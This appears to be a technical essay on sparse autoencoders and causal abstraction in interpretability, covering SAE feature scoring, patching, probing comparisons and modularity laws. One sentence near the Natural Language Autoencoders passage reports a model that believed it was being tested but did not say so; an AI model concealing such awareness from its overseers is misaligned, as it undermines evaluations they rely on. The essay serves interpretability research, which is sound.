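"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" measured interpretability with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 read five text fragments on which a feature was strongly active and wrote an explanation of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's value at every token in ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Among the first five features in one dictionary, a feature for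 the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so the explanation failed to predict that feature's values.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" compared 150 SAE features with 150 directions from each of several alternatives. The alternatives included the residual stream's own coordinates, which play the role of neurons here and were no more interpretable than random directions. They also included principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the distribution of values is as far as possible from a bell curve. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, SAE features scored much higher for interpretability than all of these.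 By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage.

The comparison with ICA was somewhat uneven. In the discussion of a companion post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, a co-author said that ICA had received 10 to 50 times less data than the SAEs because the available software was slow. He doubted that more data would help much, because ICA can't learn more directions than the space has dimensions, but he thought it was possible. The paper rules out another explanation for the gap, that an SAE feature is active only above a threshold, whereas a PCA direction has a positive value for about half of all vectors. Limiting PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions as the SAE removed only a small fraction of the difference in scores.

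The method worked less well on MLP layers. Many features there were more interpretable than neurons, but so many others were dead that a layer sometimes had fewer live features than dimensions.

### Patching features to change a name

The main causal experiment used a task called indirect object identification. Given the prompt "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". If Vanessa replaces Bob in the first sentence, the correct answer is "Vanessa". Cunningham and colleagues asked how many features they would have to change when running the model on the Bob prompt to make it respond as it would to the Vanessa prompt.

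They ran the model on both sentences and recorded the SAE's code at every token. Then they ran it again on the Bob sentence and edited the residual stream in one layer according to the formula

x′ = x + Σ (f̄ⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ

where x is the original activation vector, fⱼ is the value of feature j in the Bob sentence, f̄ⱼ is its value in the Vanessa sentence, and dⱼ is its direction. The sum covers only the features chosen for patching. For example, if a feature has the value 0.5 in the first sentence and 2 in the second, the edit adds 1.5 times its direction. In the terms of causal abstraction, this is an interchange intervention on a set of features, with the Vanessa sentence as the source.

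To measure success, the authors calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions after the edit and its predictions for the Vanessa sentence. KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. The ACDC algorithm ranked the features by how much patching them reduced the divergence, averaged over 50 examples. The authors then patched the top-ranked feature, the top two, and so on, and did the same with PCA directions and with a dictionary they trained without a sparsity penalty.

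In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, SAE features needed fewer patches than PCA directions to reduce the divergence by a given amount, and smaller edits to the activation vector. The dictionary without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The paper plots the results as curves, so it gives no single number of features that is enough to change the answer. However, the sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target, even with many features patched, because the edit leaves the reconstruction error as it was in the Bob sentence.

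The paper's abstract describes this as pinpointing the features "causally responsible" for the behavior more finely than earlier methods could. The experiment supports the comparison with PCA but does not show what any patched feature does. The edits cover every position, including that of the changed name, so a feature could alter the answer just by recording that the name is Vanessa. The paper proposes no high-level model of the task whose variables the features might match. Its ranking algorithm also treats each feature as contributing independently to the result. This independence is close to what modularity requires, but the paper assumes it for convenience and does not test it.

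They examined a few individual features more closely. Ablating one that is active on some apostrophes mainly reduced the logit for a following "s", as in "let's". Other features were active on the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". To find what a feature that predicts closing parentheses depended on, they ablated features in the previous layer one at a time, then repeated the process back through the network. Marks and colleagues later developed this tracing of causes between features much further.

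Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that their dictionaries missed information in the activations. When they replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with reconstructions, the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average prediction loss, rose from 25 to 40. This means the loss rose by about 0.47, a large drop in ability. They expected the patching result to extend to similar tasks but had tested only one. They also varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no clearly best setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into sparse features.

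### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Neither study showed that SAEs would work on a large model. Bricken and colleagues calculated that, for a layer of 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 features per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the model under study. But they saw this as an engineering problem that large AI companies were well placed to solve.

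In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Some features were active on the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. They found features for famous places, errors in code, sarcasm and deception, and steered the model with some of them. When they set one feature to a high value, the model brought the Golden Gate Bridge into all its answers. They warned that the set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether it captured the model's computations faithfully.

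The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" was also open to question. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical but largely appreciative response, pointed out that most of the time the feature is active, it is unrelated to the bridge, so the name fits only its highest values. Steering pushes a feature to high values, so successful steering may reveal little about the weak activations that are much more common in ordinary text.

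OpenAI trained its large SAE on GPT-4 in the same period. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so researchers elsewhere could study features without training their own SAEs. The release also included some transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. At the same sparsity, the transcoders harmed the language model's predictions more than the SAEs for MLP outputs did.

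### Google DeepMind's negative results

By 2025 the same Google DeepMind team had become less enthusiastic. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, they should already be useful for some practical task where they could be compared with other methods. The task they chose was detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

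The team trained detectors on layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 9B from 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts contained a harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a list of synonyms for its key words. The team expected detectors that used only a few SAE features to handle these changes well, because they would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

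Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the activation vectors did best. It scored above 0.999 on the new examples, where the score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single SAE feature could even fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features did fit it, but generalized clearly worse than the linear probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes on the SAE reconstructions also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new examples than the probe on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

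SAEs did help the team find flaws in their data. One feature separated harmful from harmless prompts unusually well because it was active on question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, which helped the linear probe as well. They decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

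In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE-based detectors on 113 classification tasks, including cases with few examples or faulty labels. On average, simple logistic regression on the raw activations did better in every setting. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers described these results as "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. They also found that simpler methods could uncover accidental patterns in datasets about as well as SAEs.

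Sam Marks objected to how the DeepMind team interpreted its experiment. He argued that even a perfect SAE, whose features captured every concept in the model, might not produce detectors that generalize better. The experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which is a different question. He thought a fairer test would let a person decide which features a classifier may use. One of the DeepMind authors answered that the team also had other reasons for its decision. Several other applications had failed, SAEs had shown many defects, and the few successes seemed contrived or confined to discovery. Marks agreed with a further reply that SAEs resemble clustering algorithms more than a method for finding a model's "true representational directions", but said he had always treated them that way.

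In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offered a way to reconcile the good and bad results. SAEs had done poorly at detecting or steering concepts that researchers already knew, but well at finding concepts, such as those that predict which news headlines people click on. A linear probe needs labeled examples of a concept, so it can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

This distinction fits most of the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether features are modular, because detecting a concept doesn't involve changing the network. A feature could be a poor detector of harmful requests and still be a separate part that researchers can change without disturbing others. The DeepMind results mainly weaken the hope that each important concept will have its own feature.

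### Where the method stands in 2026

There are also doubts about whether SAEs find the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features an SAE should find. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Researchers nevertheless continue to refine SAEs and related methods. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), for example, is about how transcoders should distribute their active features across layers.

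DeepMind and Anthropic, the two companies that did most to scale SAEs, have changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the DeepMind team said it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could improve AI safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

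*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer unsupervised tool from Anthropic that replaces the sparse code with text. One copy of a language model is trained to describe an activation vector in words, and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

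Researchers at the company Goodfire now dispute the premise that neurons are poor units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in Inception v1, the vision model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. He blames flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools for studying it. With an improved architecture but the same model size and training data, he found that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models are also sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely.

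These findings are hard to reconcile with the median score of 0 that Jermyn gave neurons in 2023, although the models are very different. Bricken and colleagues studied one layer of 512 neurons, where superposition should be severe, while Cammarata's essay covers models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis.

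## What causal abstraction means by a modular feature

Disagreements about neurons and SAE features are partly about how to divide a network into parts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., final version 2025) defines when a set of parts is modular, whether the parts are neurons, directions or SAE features. The definition requires that researchers can rewrite the network in terms of the parts, and back again, without losing anything, and that edits to the parts combine as settings of separate variables do.

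### Three kinds of intervention

A solution of a causal model is a set of values that satisfies all the variables' mechanisms at once. A network that passes information in one direction, from input to output, has exactly one solution for each input, and running the network computes it.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate three kinds of intervention with two variables. X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is true if X is greater than 5. A hard intervention fixes a value, for example by making Y true whatever X is. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with another, such as "Y is true if X is at most 5". An interventional turns the existing mechanism into a new one, for example by reversing the output of Y's mechanism. Applied once, this reversal has the same effect as the soft intervention. A second reversal restores the original mechanism, while repeating the soft intervention changes nothing.

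Researchers need interventionals when a concept is spread over neurons that also carry other concepts. In the earlier example of two neurons and two concepts, each concept lies on a diagonal between the neurons' axes. If the neurons have the values n₁ and n₂, removing the first concept while keeping the second means changing them to (n₁ − n₂)/2 and (n₂ − n₁)/2. Each new value depends on what both neurons would have computed. A hard intervention can't do this for every input, because it sets the neurons to the same values each time.

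A soft intervention could supply the right rule for the unedited network by computing the new values directly from the input. But because it replaces both neurons' mechanisms entirely, it would also erase any earlier edit to the second concept. An interventional starts from the existing mechanisms, so it preserves the earlier edit.

### Two laws for separate parts

An interventional can change a model in any way at all, and most such changes don't isolate a part of it. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for sets of interventionals that combine in the same way as hard interventions. Hard interventions obey two laws:

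- If two interventions target different variables, their order makes no difference.
- If two interventions target the same variable, the later one cancels the earlier one.

A set of interventions with this structure is an intervention algebra. The paper's example is a model whose variables are whole numbers, with interventionals that each fix one digit. To set digit p of a number x to q, counting digits from the right and starting at zero, one computes

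x − (digit p of x) · 10ᵖ + q · 10ᵖ

Setting the tens digit of 472 to 9 gives 472 − 70 + 90 = 492, and then setting the units digit to 5 gives 495. Reversing the order gives 475 and then 495, so the first law holds. Setting the tens digit of 472 to 9 and then to 3 gives 432, the same result as setting it directly to 3, so the second law holds too. The digits behave as separate variables, although the original model has only one variable for the whole number.

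Reversing a true-or-false variable breaks the second law, because two reversals cancel out instead of having the effect of one. Addition also breaks it, because adding 10 twice raises a number by 20. Steering twice with the same vector likewise moves the activations twice as far. Adding a fixed amount to a feature therefore can't belong to an intervention algebra, but setting the feature to a chosen value can.

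The paper proves that interventions obeying the two laws act exactly like hard interventions on some set of variables, even if those variables don't appear in the original model. This is because we can reduce any sequence of these interventions to a standard form, a list of variables and their values, by deleting every setting that a later one cancels and sorting the rest. For example, "tens digit to 9, units digit to 5, tens digit to 3" reduces to "tens digit to 3, units digit to 5".

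### Rewriting a network in new variables

The digits are available as variables because a number and its list of digits contain the same information. A bijective translation generalizes this. It is a reversible function τ that turns each complete setting of the old variables into a complete setting of the new ones. The translated model has its own mechanisms. If F stands for all the old mechanisms together and v′ for a setting of the new variables, the mechanism for a new variable X is

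Fₓ′(v′) = [τ(F(τ⁻¹(v′)))]ₓ

The formula translates v′ back into the old variables, applies the old mechanisms, translates the result into the new variables and reads off the value of X.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network that computes "p and q". The inputs p and q are 1 for true and 0 for false. The network has two hidden units, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8:

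h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer contains the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Each unit depends on both inputs. A translation that rotates the hidden layer back gives two new variables:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

In the translated model, each hidden variable carries one input, and the network outputs "true" if 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ is greater than 1.8. Its behavior is unchanged.

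Intervening on y₁ in the original network means letting the network compute h₁ and h₂, rotating them, overwriting y₁, and rotating back. This is called an interventional, because the new values of h₁ and h₂ depend on what the old mechanisms produced. The paper proves that such edits form an intervention algebra for any reversible translation.

Geiger and colleagues combine the two ideas by counting variables as modular features if a bijective translation gives access to them and the interventions on them form an intervention algebra. Their examples include perpendicular directions, attention heads and individual activations. Individual activations qualify because setting one leaves the others unchanged, and the translation can be the identity map.

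A polysemantic neuron therefore meets the definition. In the 45-degree example, both the neurons and the diagonals are modular features of the same network, but only the diagonals match the concepts. Modularity in this sense concerns only how the parts fit together, so a modular part need not be meaningful. To say that a part plays the role of a concept, researchers also need a high-level model that contains the concept.

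### Matching a network to an algorithm

A high-level model must predict the effects of interventions, which it can't do if its variables combine things that have different effects. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, recounts an example from a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues that laid the groundwork for the theory. Studies of total cholesterol seemed to show that raising it could make heart disease both more and less likely. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL and LDL, which affect the heart differently. "Raise total cholesterol" is not a well-defined intervention because its effect depends on which kind goes up.

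Rubenstein and colleagues' condition, exact transformation, rules out such variables. It requires that intervening on the detailed model, solving it and translating the solution into high-level terms always gives the same result as translating the intervention and solving the high-level model.

Constructive abstraction also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, and no low-level variable may belong to two groups. A function computes the value of each high-level variable from the values in its group. Low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the high-level model go into a leftover group.

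Geiger and colleagues show that any such correspondence can be built by ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values whose differences are irrelevant. They illustrate the last of these with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the bird pecks because the target is crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. A good high-level model therefore has one value, "red", instead of a separate value for each shade.

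Their main example of abstraction is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square) give "false" because only the first pair matches. An obvious algorithm computes whether each pair matches, stores the results in two intermediate variables, and outputs "true" if the variables are equal.

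Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to implement this algorithm. The idea is easiest to follow in a simplified version where a single number represents each shape. Two hidden neurons compare the first pair, a and b, by computing ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Both are zero if the shapes match, and otherwise exactly one is positive. Their sum is therefore the size of the difference, which we can call d₁. Another two neurons compare the second pair and give d₂. Later layers compute

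|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂

This is zero if both pairs match, negative if neither does, and positive if exactly one does, so its sign determines the answer. The first two hidden neurons form the group for "the first pair matches", and the other two form the group for "the second pair matches".

Running the network on inputs determines the function that maps a group's state to a high-level value. If an input has a matching first pair, the first group's state on that input counts as "match". If two inputs put the group in the same state but only one has a matching first pair, the abstraction fails.

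Suppose the base input is two pentagons, then a triangle and a square, and the source input is a square and a pentagon, then two triangles. The correct answer for both is "false", because exactly one pair matches in each. An experimenter runs the network on the base input while holding the first group in the state it had on the source input. In the high-level model, neither pair now matches, so the output should be "true". If the network outputs "true", which is not the correct answer for either input alone, that is good evidence that the group carries the first comparison rather than the network's final answer.

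With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate variable. Taking the values of the two variables from different sources gives another 531,441 combinations. The handmade network's output matches the algorithm's on all of them.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match a high-level model perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how closely they match, as the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model agree. If the base and source are always the same input, this measure equals the network's ordinary accuracy on the task.

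A high percentage should be compared with a baseline. In the equality task with shapes drawn at random, a pair matches a third of the time, so the base and source differ on whether the first pair matches in four cases out of nine. In the other five, swapping the first variable should leave the answer unchanged. In a network that solves the task, a group of neurons with no effect on the output would therefore score 56%.

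The measure is one of a family that Geiger and colleagues call approximate transformations. Researchers can choose how to compare the two models' results, which interventions to include and how often, and whether to report an average or some other statistic. An earlier proposal by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern used the largest disagreement instead of the average. This standard is much stricter, and may be better where a single failure would be dangerous.

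Steering experiments can identify ways to control a network that have nothing to do with how it normally solves a task. For example, Geiger and colleagues describe an activation vector that has the same value on every input. Steering it may change the output dramatically, but an interchange intervention on it never will, because the value taken from any source input is the same as the one it replaces.

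### Rotations: PCA and distributed alignment search

PCA satisfies the definition of modular features exactly, but only if all the components are kept, since dropping the small ones would lose information. It produces as many perpendicular directions as the activation vectors have entries. Multiplying a vector by the matrix of these directions rotates it, possibly with a reflection, and multiplying by the transpose reverses this. An experimenter can therefore set one component without changing the others.

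PCA also shows that modular features need not be interpretable. In Cunningham and colleagues' ratings, PCA directions were much less interpretable than SAE features in the early layers of a small model. PCA directions depend only on how the activations vary, so they need not correspond to concepts.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a rotation that matches concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed it because earlier work on causal abstraction had to search through possible groups of neurons by brute force and assumed that each high-level variable would have its own group. The second assumption can mislead researchers, as in the "p and q" network, whose high-level model has one variable for p and one for q. Suppose p is false and q is true in the base input, both are true in the source input, and the experimenter wants to transfer only p. The answer should become "true".

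| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with y₁ from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Swapping the first hidden unit gives the wrong answer, but swapping the first rotated coordinate, which changes both hidden units, gives the right one. An experimenter who tested only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate variables for p and q.

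In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. The researcher writes down a high-level model, picks a place in the network and decides how many rotated coordinates each high-level variable gets. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, and on a source input for each variable under test, and record the activation vectors at the chosen place.
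2. Multiply all these vectors by a matrix Q, which is constrained to be a rotation.
3. In the base's rotated vector, replace each variable's coordinates with those from its source.
4. Rotate the result back with the inverse of Q and let the network finish its run on the base input.
5. Make the matching intervention in the high-level model, and adjust Q by gradient descent so that the network's output moves closer to the high-level model's.

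The loss is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit the right answer. Training changes only Q and leaves the network's weights fixed. Because Q remains a rotation, the features are exactly modular at every step, even if they match the high-level model badly.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a simple network on hierarchical equality and used DAS to look for the two intermediate variables. They found a rotation with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that they could not find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm without a rotation. Under that paper's definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network.

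A second experiment also reached 100%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The high-level model had one variable, for whether the first word implies the second, and DAS found coordinates that behaved just like it. But these coordinates split into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so the network was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. The coordinates for "this pair matches" in the equality network didn't split this way, which is better evidence that the equality network had computed the relation itself.

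DAS requires researchers to find the right number of coordinates for each variable by trial and error. Boundless DAS, an extension from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate an adjustable weight that determines how much of the source's value goes into the mixture. The paper reports that the method found true-or-false variables in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, as the model worked on a simple numerical task. The variables still matched when the inputs and their context varied.

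Even an ordinary linear probe can supply modular features. The directions it uses become the first few coordinates of a rotated space, and perpendicular directions become the rest. This rotation is valid whether or not the network uses the first few coordinates to represent the concept that the probe predicts. To test whether it does, Geiger and colleagues suggest aligning those coordinates with the concept and running interchange interventions.

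### Why the theory does not assume directions

Geiger and colleagues allow any reversible translation in their definition, including non-linear ones. Rotations should be enough if the linear representation hypothesis is true, but they worry that assuming it would rule out real structure in some networks.

Separate parts need not be directions, as the digits of a number show. The digits can change one at a time, but multiplying the number by a fixed constant doesn't give its tens digit. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat their input. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. For example, if a symbol in first place adds its direction at full length and one in second place adds it at a tenth of that length, the sequence "A, A" gives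 1.1 times the direction for A. Finding the second symbol requires first subtracting the larger contribution of the first, so the researchers compared these representations to onions, whose layers have to be peeled off in order.

The onion networks were small and trained on an artificial task. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case where a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. Some features in such models need more than one dimension, like the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week, but a rotation can still isolate them. For the days of the week, it can isolate the plane that contains the circle, and the whole plane can serve as one variable.

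DAS can use functions other than rotations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it using a learnable invertible function that sets aside some of the new coordinates for activity that doesn't affect the behavior under study. More flexible functions can find structure that rotations miss, but they risk fitting almost any algorithm to almost any network.

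Geiger and colleagues treat the choice of features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. The hypothesis is that the chosen coordinates are useful for explaining the network, and it fails if swapping their values between runs doesn't have the effects that a high-level model predicts. Experiments don't test whether a set of rotated coordinates is modular, because that follows from the mathematics.

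### Where sparse autoencoders fit in

Geiger and colleagues group SAEs with PCA as unsupervised methods for learning modular features. They treat the encoder as the translation and the decoder as its inverse. The inverse is only approximate because an SAE never reconstructs activation vectors perfectly.

DAS starts with a high-level model, so the coordinates it learns already have an assigned meaning when training finishes, but it can't find a variable missing from that model. An SAE needs no high-level model and may find unexpected concepts, but someone must then work out which features correspond to which variables.

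The paper describes two ways to do this. The simpler one trains a linear probe to predict the high-level variable from the features, with a penalty that makes the probe rely on only a few of them. This selects features by correlation, so it can pick ones that the network doesn't use. The alternative, differential binary masking, selects features by their effects. It learns a mask that determines which features to take from the source and which to keep from the base, so that the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. The mask can assign many features to one variable, so an SAE can pass this kind of test even if no single feature matches the concept.

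## Where sparse autoencoders depart from the definition

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs don't meet their definition. Only an SAE that reconstructed every activation vector perfectly could count as a bijective translation, so they classify real SAEs as approximate transformations of the network. The quality of the approximation depends on the size and content of the reconstruction errors. But their account overestimates what perfect reconstruction guarantees, because an SAE can reconstruct every activation vector exactly and still have features that break both laws for separate variables.

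### What "approximate" means

How good an approximate transformation looks depends on the researcher's choice of similarity measure, distribution over interventions and summary statistic. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with one model that adds two whole numbers and a simpler one that adds only their last digits. To compare them, we keep just the last digit of every number in the first model. For 13 and 24, both models give 7. For 17 and 25, the first gives 42, whose last digit is 2, while the second gives 7 + 5 = 12, so they differ by 10. This happens whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. If all pairs are equally likely, the same two models differ by 4.5 on average and by 10 at most, and they agree exactly 55% of the time.

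The usual scores for SAEs, variance explained and loss recovered, fit this scheme with different similarity measures. Both average over ordinary text, and the only intervention they test is replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction. They leave out interventions that change a feature, which are the only ones that bear on modularity.

The similarity measure matters too. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two sets of reconstructions can have the same sparsity and squared error but preserve different information. For example, suppose the activation vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and another as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Each uses one feature per vector and has a total squared error of 0.25. A later layer that reads only the first coordinate would receive its usual input from the first SAE but only half of it from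 the second.

### How large the errors are and what they contain

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of 329 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation vector. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. It would have explained almost none if the errors were pure noise.

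Shrinkage accounts for only part of this. The reconstructions in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs were about 10% too short, but if the map only corrected their length, its predictions would point in the same direction as the activation vectors. The cosine similarity between the predictions and the activations was only about 0.5. The size of the errors was even easier to predict than their direction: a linear probe explained 70 to 95% of the variance in their squared length. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

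The part of the error that the linear map can't predict seems to be harder to remove. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew at fixed sparsity. Searching more thoroughly for the best code with the same dictionary reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed this part. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. These left 59% of the variance unexplained in the unpredictable part and 54% in the predictable part, and the features from the unpredictable part were slightly less interpretable. They suspect that the unpredictable part contains fewer directions that a larger SAE could learn. These differences are modest, but they fit Gao and colleagues' extrapolation that some error would remain even with unlimited features.

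When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstructions while the model ran, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

It is less clear whether the errors do more damage than their size would suggest. Engels and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee that replacing activation vectors with reconstructions raised the model's loss more than moving them the same distance in a random direction. Two follow-up studies instead moved the vectors along the difference between two real activation vectors, and the gap disappeared. Random changes probably do less damage because they miss much of the information the network uses. SAE errors therefore do more damage than random changes of the same size, but may do no more than realistic ones.

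Training an SAE on a narrower range of text reduces its error but does not eliminate the part that is not linearly predictable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The clinical SAEs had smaller errors, but this part made up a larger share of them.

Some of the error may come from concepts that need more than one dimension. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trains SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points arranged in a circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, with different features active on each, and this slightly lowered their loss. One hypothesis, based on this toy data, is that an SAE on a language model might keep using new features in this way instead of learning rarer concepts, which would then remain in the error.

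Structured errors are a problem for modularity because they can contain part of a concept. If an experimenter removes the concept's feature, the part left in the error may still influence later layers.

### Perfect reconstruction is not enough

A bijective translation must pair each setting of the old variables with exactly one setting of the new ones, and every new setting must have a partner. If the new variables are separate, every combination of their values is a possible setting, so the translation must reach all of them. An SAE can't do this when its dictionary has more directions than the layer has dimensions. Its decoder turns every code into an activation vector, but its encoder produces only a small fraction of the possible codes.

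Bricken and colleagues' main SAE encodes an activation vector of 512 numbers as a code of 4,096 feature values. The possible codes therefore fill a region of at most 512 dimensions inside a 4,096-dimensional space. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed usually gives a code outside that region, which no activation vector produces. The decoder still turns this code into an activation vector, but encoding that vector gives a different code.

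The toy dictionary from earlier shows the consequences. Its directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal between them, and its encoder keeps only the largest score. Suppose each of the network's activation vectors lies along one of these directions, so the SAE reconstructs them all perfectly. We start at (2, 0), whose code is (2, 0, 0), and re-encode the vector after each edit.

| Edits | Vector after first edit | New code | Vector after second edit |
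|---|---|---|---|
| Set feature 2 to 2, then feature 1 to 0 | (2, 2) | (0, 0, 2.83) | (2, 2) |
| Set feature 1 to 0, then feature 2 to 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Set feature 2 to 2, then feature 2 to 0 | (2, 2) | (0, 0, 2.83) | (2, 2) |

Setting feature 2 to 2 gives the code (2, 2, 0), which decodes to (2, 2). The encoder maps this vector to 2.83 units of feature 3 and zero for the other features. Setting feature 1 to zero then changes nothing, and we end at (2, 2). Making the same two edits in the reverse order gives (0, 2). The order should make no difference for separate variables, so the first law fails.

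In the last row, the second edit should cancel the first and leave the vector at (2, 0), the same result as setting feature 2 to 0 directly. But feature 2 is already zero after re-encoding, so the second edit changes nothing and the second law fails too. The SAE reconstructs every vector in the table exactly, so reconstruction error can't be the cause.

Even if two features could be active, an encoder that selects the sparsest code would still use only one for (2, 2), since one is enough to describe it. The diagonal direction is a realistic addition. For example, if a dictionary has a "comma" feature, an experimenter who activates "punctuation mark" and "this particular mark" together might find that the encoder activates only "comma".

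The failure of the two laws follows from the definitions, and other researchers have made closely related points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that if a concept's activation vectors lie on a curved surface, changing one feature moves a vector off the surface instead of along it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) describe a "round-trip property", which says that decoding a sparse code and encoding the result should return the same code. They use it to explain how separately trained TopK SAEs can learn the same features, not to analyze edits.

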